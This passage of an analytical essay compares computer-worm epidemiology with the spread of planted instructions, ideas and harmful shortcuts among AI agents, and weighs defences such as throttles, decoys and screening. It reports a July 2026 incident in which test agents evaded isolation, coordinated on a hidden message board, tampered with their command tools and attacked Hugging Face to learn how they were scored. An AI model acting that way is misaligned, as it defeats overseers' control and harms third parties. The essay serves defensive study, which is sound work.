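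- **New public repositories.** Unit 42 found 453 repositories matching ChainDrop's pattern in just five accounts, or about 90 each. Few people create that many, so GitHub could set a cap that most users would never notice. It would limit the leak of stolen credentials, and therefore only indirectly the spread.

The first and last of these limits closely resemble the virus throttle. The worm makes no unusual network contacts, but it publishes at an unusual rate, which the registry and the code host can measure.

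Checks on content have been less reliable. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a known version of the worm got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases in September 2026. Provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, doesn't prove that the package is safe either. The May attack produced the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Unit 42 explains that the record is accurate even when the build system it names is running an attacker's code.

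### Worms driven by an AI model

An ordinary worm has a fixed set of exploits, and N is the number of machines with those flaws. A worm that uses a language model can look for a different weakness on each machine, which makes N larger and much harder to estimate. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a prototype they built to test this. They ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices, and had given every machine common weaknesses.

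In seven days without human direction, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of infection was seven generations. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so patching any one flaw would not have stopped it.

The prototype spread much more slowly than older worms. In HP's laboratory, Nimda infected 16 vulnerable machines in just over 20 minutes, whereas the prototype infected a new machine about every eight hours. A throttle set to one new address a second is unlikely to detect attacks at that pace, though it might detect the worm surveying the network for targets. The researchers deliberately did not conceal the worm, so its traffic in the test is a poor guide to the traffic of a criminal's version.

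The worm also needs computing power. It installed its model only on machines with a suitable graphics processor, and copies on smaller devices sent their queries to one of those machines. A contact-based detector could use this traffic, because a printer has no ordinary reason to keep exchanging messages with a workstation. Rate limits at AI companies would not help, since the worm runs a freely available model on machines it has compromised.

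David Lie of the University of Toronto, who was not directly involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" but said that AI can also find and fix the same weaknesses (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). Experts were more sceptical about an earlier study of AI self-replication. They expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files around a monitored company network would look suspicious, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. This objection applies less to the Toronto worm, because its model runs on a single graphics processor and doesn't have to be copied to every machine.

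In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might soon spread across household devices, and that this could be months away for cheap, freely available models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The company had experimented with low-cost Android TV boxes and several models, each with an assigned role. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the research did not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild, so there is no outbreak whose growth anyone could measure. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considered the threat "less novel than it seems". Botnets have been spreading through badly secured household devices for years without AI.

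A worm that carries its own model is also much larger than those botnets' programs. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models in Anthropic's tests, has about nine billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 4.5 gigabytes, about 11 million times the size of Slammer. Sending one copy over a 20-megabit home connection would take half an hour. TV boxes download that much every day but rarely upload it, so an internet provider could look for large uploads instead of counting contacts. Instructions that pass between existing AI agents don't need to carry a model, because each agent already has one to run them.

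## What spreads among AI agents, and how has its spread been measured?

An agent reads messages and files as part of its work and may act on what it finds there, so text can spread among agents without exploiting any software flaw. Researchers have measured the spread of three things. The closest to a worm's code is an instruction, planted by an attacker, that tells each agent to remember it and pass it on. Agents can also persuade each other to adopt an idea or a goal. Finally, an agent can pick up a shortcut from its peers, such as a way to cheat on a test, because it helps with the agent's own task, so a shortcut can spread even if nobody set out to spread it.

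In each case, infection takes two steps. An agent is exposed when it reads the content, and it adopts the content when it then acts on it or retains it. Early in an outbreak, R is the number of other agents that one infected agent exposes, multiplied by the probability that each adopts the content. A Code Red scan had a one in 11,930 chance of finding a victim, but adoption rates above one half are common among AI agents, so R depends heavily on the number of exposures. Experimenters usually set that number, directly or through the tasks they assign.

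### Planted instructions in shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tests assistants that never talk to each other. Each works for one person and has a private memory. The people share files with one another and ask their assistants to read, write and edit them. At the start, one file contains a planted instruction. An assistant counts as infected if its memory retains the instruction's goal, which can range from a preference for a brand of cola to running an attacker's software.

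The main experiment used 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants and ran each group twice with each of four models:

| Model | Adoption after exposure | Assistants infected, on average | Runs with a chain of four or more infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.76 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 98% | 76% |

Limited exposure to the planted content held back the spread more than assistants' resistance to it did. When a clean assistant read a file, the file carried the content 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model, partly because infected assistants often left it out of what they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included the planted goal in about 85% of their new files, and the other two models did so about half as often.

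The researchers measured these rates after tuning the attack text for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tried Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 runs because of the cost, before they had a text that spread reliably.

The attack also used a service run by the attacker, which restored the full text whenever an infected assistant wrote a file. The researchers tested a version without the service on one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This version infected 21% of assistants on average, and only 12% of runs had a chain of three. The test counted an assistant as infected only if it had also kept the instruction to pass the content on. By that stricter count, the main experiment infected 32% to 73% of assistants.

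### Growth and superspreading

To follow longer outbreaks, the researchers built three communities of 30 assistants and planted three files in each. Each model ran once in each community, for up to 60 time steps. The content reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two. The researchers then worked out who had infected whom from the order in which assistants read files:

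| Model | R, infected in steps 0–15 | Assistants behind that figure | R, infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 25 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 30 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 29 | 0.68 |

There were so few early infections that a single assistant can change the early R. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it the early R for Kimi-K2.6 would be 1.4. The early R also depends on the schedule of tasks, which the researchers designed so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every assistant. An early R somewhat above 1 is therefore partly a product of the design.

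An R above 1 normally means exponential growth, but the number of infected assistants rose roughly in a straight line, by about one every two time steps. The paper's explanation is that the exchange of files limited the spread and R fell as clean assistants ran out. The small population is probably just as important. Starting from three infected assistants, the number can double only a little over three times before all 30 have the content, leaving little room for exponential growth. The schedule also averaged only about three tasks per time step for the whole community, however many assistants were infected. A community of thousands would have far more tasks in each step. If R stayed at the overall early average of 1.7 and each round of infection took ten steps, the typical interval in these runs, infections in that larger community would double about every 14 steps.

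The spread was also uneven. Across the 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, and the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance explains some of this. The average infected assistant infected at most 0.9 others, so even if all had been equally likely to pass the content on, about 41% would have infected no one and the top 20% would have caused just over half of the transmissions. The rest is superspreading, in which a few cases cause a disproportionate share of an outbreak. The degree of superspreading with Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was close to epidemiologists' estimates for SARS and COVID-19. There was none with GPT-5.6 Luna, and no assistant infected more than three others.

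The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 assistants directly, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. Well-connected assistants had more readers but were no easier to infect than others with the same amount of work. Of the 42 assistants that were not infected, 25 had never read a file that the judge found infected. The other 17 had read one without adopting its content, and 15 of those ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

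A single file could cause most of the infections in a run. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. The file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections, including those that the 14 went on to cause. In another run, one branch of the outbreak caused no new infections for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants, because its files were still in circulation.

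Clearing an assistant's memory leaves its infected files in place, and they can infect other agents that read them or reinfect the same assistant. Code Red, by contrast, stopped scanning from a machine as soon as the owner restarted it.

### Where does an R of 21 to 32 come from?

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher R for planted instructions that spread through messages, web pages and add-on packages. It tested OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, which *Share-Borne AI Virus* also used.

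The researchers measured how often an infected agent infects another. In 2,250 trials with five models, the instruction took hold, ran and was ready to spread again in 63% of cases, from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the success rate on the first attempt was 22% to 62%. They also ran 90 chains of up to five infections. The average chain length was 4.8 when the instruction travelled in add-on packages and 3.0 when agents had to write it out themselves, because the wording weakened each time they rewrote it.

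The projection combines these success rates with two assumptions. The first is that each infected agent is in contact with five others per cycle of interaction, which gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 to 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle. The second is that people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Zhang and colleagues convert both figures to continuous rates and divide:

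R = ln(1 + contacts × success rate) / −ln(1 − share cleaned)

The same formula gives very different answers for other assumptions:

| Contacts per cycle | Infected agents cleaned per cycle | R at 40% success | R at 84% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21 | 32 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The top row is the published projection. The paper also concludes that if half of the infected agents were cleaned each cycle, 37% to 58% of agents would still be infected at any time. Both projections assume five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle and the same cleaning, the outbreak would die out for every model tested.

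The projection's population of 40,000 agents comes from OpenClaw's own usage figures, but it has no effect on R. The projection assumes that agents mix evenly, so it leaves out the kind of unevenness found in the file-sharing runs.

The gap between the file-sharing experiment's R of about 2 and AgentWorm's R of about 30 is weak evidence of which attack is more contagious, because the two figures measure different things. The first counts infections that happened in a community of 30, while the second projects how many infections one agent would cause over 20 cycles if it never ran short of uninfected contacts. Adoption was, if anything, higher in the file-sharing experiment.

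### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) studied the spread of ideas ranging from whale conservation to the supremacy of AI over humans. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with an idea and a drive to spread it. After each agent had taken 30 turns, another model read the agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

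The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign ideas spread much more widely. When the first agent could message only one teammate, few ideas spread beyond that teammate.

Harmful content also spread less in the file-sharing experiment. When the goals threatened security, the share of infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

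A second experiment imitated a large, loose network. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. If the second agent had adopted the content, it went on to meet a new partner. For content that asked agents to carry out some action, the success rate depended on where the agent had saved it:

| Agent passing on the content | Partner infected |
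|---|---|
| The first agent | 61% |
| Later agents that saved it in their standing instructions | 55% |
| Later agents that saved it in another file | 17% |

An agent loads its standing instructions every time it starts. Agents that had saved the content elsewhere usually failed to pass it on because they never brought it up. Since 88% of later agents had saved it in their standing instructions, the average success rate was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if each meeting succeeds with probability p, the content spreads exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others, which is more than two at a 50% success rate.

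Infections practically disappeared when the researchers added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought. The protection held when the researchers searched for new wording to defeat it. In many cases the warned agent even persuaded its infected partner to remove the content. But the warning described exactly the kind of content that the agents then met, and it might do less against a shortcut that looks like ordinary help from a colleague.

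Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents kept working on those tasks and failed to pass the content on. Agents were also more likely to treat messages as suspicious if they seemed to come from a social network.

Ideas changed as they passed between agents, which makes their spread hard to measure, because a count based on the original idea would miss later versions. In some chains, agents kept infecting each other at the same rate while the original idea faded. One message about the rights of AI systems turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real, and no longer mentioned rights. Another began with America's technological dominance and ended as remarks about the Linux system the agents were running on.

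There is little sign so far of successful spread among AI agents outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts carrying planted instructions within 72 hours, but that measures only potential exposure. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook and no evidence that any had been very successful. Ideas they had evolved also failed to spread through a local copy of the site, where other posts diluted them. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

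### Shortcuts that agents pick up from peers

An agent that would never come up with a forbidden shortcut may still follow one that someone else has started. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this at Tencent in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, using RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios in which an agent can take real actions inside a sealed environment. The benchmark counts harm only when the agent carries out a prohibited action.

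Each scenario has three versions. The agent receives a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or a record of work in which the same harmful plan is already under way, with an instruction to continue. Across four model configurations, agents did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of cases when given the unfinished work. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to do harm when continuing the work than when asked directly.

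With 20 scenarios, 5% is a single case, and zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The difference from 40% to 95% is still far too large to be chance. A bigger uncertainty is whether agents would respond the same way to a real colleague. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe records and inserted them as the agent's own earlier work, which may carry more authority than a message from a stranger. They measured one step of adoption and did not show agents passing a shortcut along a chain.

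If the rates are roughly right, some agent in a large group is likely to misbehave even though each one rarely does. For example, if 20,000 agents each had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a forbidden shortcut (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one would do so is 86%. Whether the shortcut then spreads depends on which other agents can read about it.

### The July 2026 incident as a growth record

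The largest recorded case of shortcuts spreading among agents happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with at least tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. Some agents discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal server for software packages. Many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

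OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted 53 agents that had posted within three hours of that message and 76 within six. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack.

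| Period | Agents on the board | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| Next 3 hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
| From then to the end of 13 July | 76 to about 1,200 | about 29 hours |

A worm's doubling time stays roughly constant while most of its potential victims are uninfected. Here the doubling time grew more than tenfold within six hours, although the board never reached more than about 6% of the agents launched. One likely reason is that agents had to find the board themselves. Those with impossible tasks were already searching the package server for a way out, so a group of them found the board almost at once, and others found it later through their own searches.

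Several other things shaped the curve. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the board, so part of the later growth came from a larger population. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model behind most of the activity had trained during a period when agents were already using an earlier message board on the same server, so some of these agents may have been ready to look for a board before any peer influenced them. For all these reasons, we cannot estimate R from the record.

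The evidence on adoption is clearer. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board in that period, and newcomers joined the attack very quickly. This adoption rate is as high as any measured in the laboratory, but these agents had already chosen to use an unauthorised board, so it is weak evidence of how other agents would have behaved.

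Most of them seem to have joined because the attack suited their own aims. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scoring system, while 25 were following an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.)

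Two agents can behave identically without one having copied the other. One agent created a mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and its mailbox caught on. The first agent that Wijk and colleagues could show had copied the idea did so about eight hours after that. By the end of 13 July, the board held 19,504 messages involving mailboxes. Someone who had only the message counts would probably have traced all of these messages back to the first mailbox.

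OpenAI's monitoring had picked up earlier activity of this kind. On 27 June, a security tool reported a port sweep, a form of scanning, inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, the company moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the old messages. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

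The alert that led OpenAI to shut the board down came on 19 July, 11 days after the first message and six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A monitoring tool raised it because of unusual requests involving the package server's access rights, not because of the number of agents on the board. A virus throttle would have treated the package server as one familiar host.

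## Which worm signatures and limits would work on networks of AI agents?

A scanning worm is easy to spot because nearly all of its contacts fail. Content that spreads among AI agents may need only one or two exposures to infect each new agent, and it often travels in messages and files that the agents would have exchanged anyway. Such a network still produces events that some worm defences could count, but hardly anyone has tested these defences on agents, so most of what can be said about how they would carry over is inference.

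### How few exposures are enough

Suppose one infected agent exposes d clean agents before it stops spreading the content, and each of them adopts it with probability q. Then

R = dq

The outbreak dies out if d is below 1/q. This is the scan-budget rule again, with adoption in place of a successful scan, but the numbers are very different:

| What spreads | Chance of infection per contact (q) | Largest safe number of contacts (1/q) |
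|---|---|---|
| Code Red, random scans | 0.008% | 11,930 |
| AgentWorm, with the strictest written warnings | 37% | 2.7 |
| AgentWorm, Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| File-borne instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.4 |
| AgentWorm, Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 1.2 |
| File-borne instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1 |

Here d counts exposures, so one post in a channel that 50 other agents read counts as 50. If only 5% of those agents adopt the content, R is still 2.5.

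Defenders cannot easily rely on lowering q, so the remaining option is to lower d. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that an agent worm exploits instruction-following, which is what makes agents useful, so no patch removes the weakness. It also cites tests in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Limits without cleaning

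AgentWorm's model shows how far a limit on d can go by itself. Let k be the number of contacts an infected agent makes per cycle and g the share of infected agents that people clean per cycle. New infections multiply the number of infected agents by 1 + kq in each cycle, and cleaning then leaves a share 1 − g of them. The outbreak shrinks if (1 + kq)(1 − g) is below 1, which means

kq < g/(1 − g)

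| Cleaned per cycle | Contacts allowed at 40% success | Contacts allowed at 84% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 5% | One every 7.6 cycles | One every 16 cycles |
| 20% | One every 1.6 cycles | One every 3.4 cycles |
| 50% | 2.5 per cycle | 1.2 per cycle |

At the five contacts per cycle that Zhang and colleagues assume, people would have to clean 67% to 81% of infected agents every cycle. The allowance in the 50% row is also somewhat high, because it assumes people can clean an agent in the same cycle it is infected. If they can clean only agents infected in earlier cycles, the condition becomes kq < g, which halves the allowance at 50% and barely changes it at 5%.

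The top row matters most because if nobody cleans infected agents, no contact rate above zero is low enough to stop the spread. Even with a limit of one contact every ten cycles, the number of infected agents would double about every 11 cycles if 63% of contacts succeeded. Infected agents are also unlikely to clean themselves. In 90 trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times, and the planted instruction was still in its configuration file every time.

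A rate limit on agents therefore provides more time for cleaning, as it did for worms. A cap on total exposures could work without cleaning, but only if the cap were one or two.

### Contact novelty

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a new address is another agent, a channel or an outside service that it has not written to recently. Throttling messages to these would slow an infected agent that works through a contact list.

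It would miss most of the spread that researchers have measured. AgentWorm adds its text to ordinary replies in channels the agent already uses. In the file-sharing experiments, the assistants never contact each other, because their users pass the files along.

In the main file-sharing attack, however, infected assistants do make one unusual contact when they send their files to a service run by the attacker. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 96% to 100% of them did so. The destination is new to each assistant and the same for all of them. The paper recommends a list of approved outside hosts, or asking the user before an upload to a new one. It did not test either as a detector, but the attack spread much less in the version without the service, so blocking the service should help.

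A throttle for agents should count what they write, which is more useful than counting what they read. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes an account that collected posts from across Moltbook, the social network for agents, and never posted or commented. The account would look like a scanner under any count of contacts, but it could not infect anyone.

### Refusals in place of failed connections

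An agent that recognises a planted instruction may refuse it, and a platform could treat refusals like failed connections. If the platform cuts off a sender at the first refusal, an infected agent whose attempts each succeed with probability q makes q/(1 − q) successful attempts on average before it is cut off. This average is below 1 only if q is below one half.

AgentWorm's first attempt succeeded 22% of the time on agents running Kimi-K2.5, 46% on Nemotron-3-Super, 48% on GLM-5, 54% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 62% on Minimax-M2.5. By this rule, instant cut-off would contain the worm among agents running the first three models but not the other two. Schechter and colleagues' test for scanning worms could wait for ten failures because a random scanner almost never succeeds.

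Even this is optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Minimax-M2.5 to garbled output rather than refusals. There would often be no refusal to report. Agents also refuse many harmless requests. No published test has used refusals this way, and they would have been scarce in the July 2026 attack, since nearly every agent on the message board joined it.

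### Decoys in place of telescopes

A decoy agent has an account and an inbox but no assigned work, so any unsolicited message it receives is suspicious. It works like an unused internet address, with the advantage that the messages are usually readable.

A worm that wastes few contacts sends few of them to decoys. Code Red needed 11,930 scans per infection, of which a /8 telescope received about 47. If 1% of the agents on a platform were decoys and infected agents picked targets at random with a 63% success rate, the decoys would receive one message for every 63 infections. That would be enough for a warning on a platform with tens of thousands of agents, but far too little to measure the worm's growth. Decoys would receive nothing from a worm that follows existing working relationships, unless somebody had included them in shared folders and group channels.

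Decoy tools are easier to deploy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source detector that adds tools with names such as "admin_shell" to an agent's list and raises an alarm if the agent calls one. It claims 100% precision because no benign request leads to those names, an argument from the design rather than a measured false-alarm rate. A healthy agent debugging a fault might well try a tool called "internal_debug_console". The alarm would also show only that an agent was misbehaving, not whether anything had spread to it.

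Attackers can look for decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% when it did not. A decoy therefore has to differ from the published ones.

### Growth-rate alarms

A growth alarm needs a regular count, and at least one agent network has a public one. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) contains about 1,800 hourly snapshots of agent, post and comment counts, covering 78 days from late January. None of the Moltbook studies here ran a growth alarm on such data, but the platform's history suggests how one would have behaved.

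Posts rose from about 400 on 29 January to about 7,400 the next day, when the platform attracted public attention. They doubled every 5.7 hours, with no worm involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that between 11 and 12 February, posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments dropped below 10,000, which it interprets as a change from discussion to bulk generation. An alarm on total posts would probably have gone off both times.

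The early worm alarms reduced this problem by counting scans of one port at a time. The equivalent for agents would be counting posts that carry the same instruction. But agents reword what they pass on, so a count of exact copies could fall while the outbreak continued.

An alarm that measures activity over minutes could also miss a worm that spreads slowly. The AI-driven network worm that Guan and colleagues built took about five days to reach half of its test network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the worm's model.

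### A test on the July 2026 incident

The agents at OpenAI met through a package server that all of them had good reason to contact, so a count of new destinations on each agent would have found nothing. The records that Wijk and colleagues examined make it possible to ask what other counts would have shown:

| Count on the main message board | First 3 hours | Next 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents posting for the first time | 53 | 23 |
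| Messages, excluding files | 1,188 | 765 |

An alarm that waits for a steady growth rate would probably not have gone off here, because both counts jump and then fall, much like the harmless large scan in the early-warning example. Later growth would also have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI kept launching more agents. The alarm would have had to measure the share of running agents that were on the board, not just the number.

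A simple threshold would have done better. Agents were supposed to download packages from the server, not create directories on it, so the number creating directories was presumably close to zero in normal use. An alarm set at ten or twenty such agents would have gone off within three hours, about two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. This judgement is made in hindsight and assumes that somebody had thought to count directory creation.

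Counting writers is better than counting entries, because once agents learned to share files on 9 July, one agent could add thousands of entries without any new agent joining. The storage area behind the board eventually held about 20 million entries. Only 1.2 million were part of the board, and nearly nine-tenths of those were fragments of some 6,000 files.

To count writers, though, the server has to tell them apart. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package server, so an alarm would have had to identify each agent by its container. OpenAI withdrew the shared login after the outage in early July.

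Counting the agents that read the board would have given an earlier warning than counting those that posted, since an agent has to find the board before it can post. But browsing the server's listings is close to what agents normally do there, so the count of readers would have had much more background noise.

Contact novelty might also have worked on the package server's outgoing connections, since such a server should fetch only from a short list of software registries. According to OpenAI's event table, agents reached a public bug tracker at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, apparently through this server. That was 16 hours before the first message on the rebuilt server and more than three days before the breach of Hugging Face.

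OpenAI had earlier signals than these. Agents started leaving each other notes on 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the July outage, the people in charge of incident response still did not appreciate that the board existed or what it meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. More alarms would have helped only if someone had recognised communication between agents as a reason to stop the run.

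The company has since added decoys, alarms on traffic volume and wider monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. It estimates in retrospect that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor examines content, so it has no close counterpart among rate-based worm defences.

### Contact budgets and useful agents

A scan budget worked in theory because ordinary computers stayed far below it, but agents have no such margin. In the simulated workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant received between 1.2 and 4.6 files from other assistants over 10 to 20 time steps, depending on how busy the group was. On average, assistants must send as many files as they receive, so normal work already reaches or exceeds the safe budget of 1 to 1.4 exposures.

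A budget could be less damaging if it covered only risky contacts. An agent might read anything and send structured data without limit, but need approval before sending free text to more than two agents that can save the text in their memory. Nobody has measured how much useful work such a rule would block.

A related budget applies to agents that start other agents. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models this as a branching process. If each agent tries to start b others and a supervisor approves each request with probability p, each agent starts an average of R = bp new agents, and the population can grow without limit once p exceeds 1/b. With eight attempts per agent, the threshold is 12.5%. In simulations at an approval rate of 13.8%, the population reached 100,000 agents in 21% of runs.

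Takashita then capped the total number of agents that could ever start at 4,096. This held in every run, including those with an R of 2, but almost by definition, since a population capped at 4,096 cannot reach 100,000. It is still right that descendants should draw on one shared budget, because giving each new agent a fresh one puts no limit on the total.

Rate limits already interfere with legitimate agents. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, planned to collect 10,000 posts with an agent but got only 3,050 because of strict request limits and other access restrictions. Approval prompts also take time. Zhang and colleagues found one OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on them and then switched to a weaker setting.

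### Agent, platform or model provider

A limit enforced on the agent itself can use the agent's current task to judge whether a contact makes sense, but the agent may be able to remove the limit. In July, agents replaced the software that executed their commands, and at least 96 transcripts contain commands that were not what they appeared to be. The agents could have tampered with a counter running in the same container in the same way.

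Limiting named tools is also unreliable if the agent has a command line. Takashita listed the 143 tools available to one coding agent, and the agent sorted their effects into ten classes. Five of the ten were still possible through the command line after every tool named for that effect was removed. The exact number means little, because the agent did the sorting itself in one session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that a worm could persist but not spread once messaging was disabled. This is the best direct evidence that cutting contacts works, but disabling messaging also removes one of the agent's main functions.

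A platform can see who writes to whom and how many agents read each item, so it is the natural place to count d. Researchers have also come closest to testing a worm-style defence at this level. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the messages and links within teams of agents, then replaces the attacker's agents and rewrites the replies of those they have infected. Among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of attacks through tools from 67.5% to 2.1%, and that of one set of misleading prompts from 59.3% to 23.3%.

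Dealing only with the attackers was not enough, because infected agents went on spreading the false content. Worm defences had to remove every infected machine, not just the first, for the same reason. However, INFA-GUARD reads the agents' messages, and the tests lasted only three rounds of conversation, so they do not show that counting contacts alone would be enough.

A model provider could in principle notice the same instruction arriving at thousands of agents on different platforms and block it everywhere at once, as a content filter on the internet backbone would have blocked a worm. No one has published a test of such a system. The provider would have to inspect customers' text, and it could not cover agents that run on freely available models.

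Who can act also depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes networks run by one organisation, networks that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, a single organisation has less power to impose controls. A company can immediately impose a reader count or a cleaning deadline on its own agents. On the open internet, the incentives to adopt such limits are as weak as they were for the outbound throttle.

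### Limits in force in 2026

Agent platforms' limits mostly protect servers from overload or agents from known malware. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports hitting Moltbook's limit of about 100 requests a minute while collecting posts. That limit is looser than the virus throttle's 60 new addresses a minute, and it doesn't restrict the number of agents that read one post, which determines d.

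| System | Limit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | About 100 requests a minute | Any number of readers per post |
| OpenClaw, default settings | Web requests cannot go to private or internal addresses | All public addresses, and unscreened writes to memory |
| ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons | Automated malware scan | No compulsory review |
| Hermes Agent | Scanner with more than 65 rules for add-ons | Reworded versions of AgentWorm, which passed with no findings |
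| OpenAI's research systems since July | Approved outside destinations only, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work | Case-by-case exceptions for other work |

Only OpenAI's rules resemble a worm defence. The company adopted them after an outbreak, and they apply where one organisation controls every agent. Takashita notes that a fixed list of permitted contacts is harder to maintain when protocols let agents discover new tools while they run.

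### Screening, warnings and isolation

Since so few exposures are enough, checking content may be more practical than counting contacts, though counts still help in deciding what to check first. In the larger file-sharing runs, the top 20% of spreaders caused 69% of transmissions. If a platform could block everything they passed on, an early R of 1.7 would fall to about 0.5. Nobody knows in advance which assistants those will be, but the largest spreaders were also the most widely read. A platform could therefore screen any file before, say, its third reader opens it, which would work like a contact budget for the file.

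*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a screen at the next step, when an assistant saves something to memory. A classifier checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that looked like instructions. That is a high rate of false alarms if each one interrupts the user. An attacker could also adapt the wording to evade the classifier, which the paper did not test.

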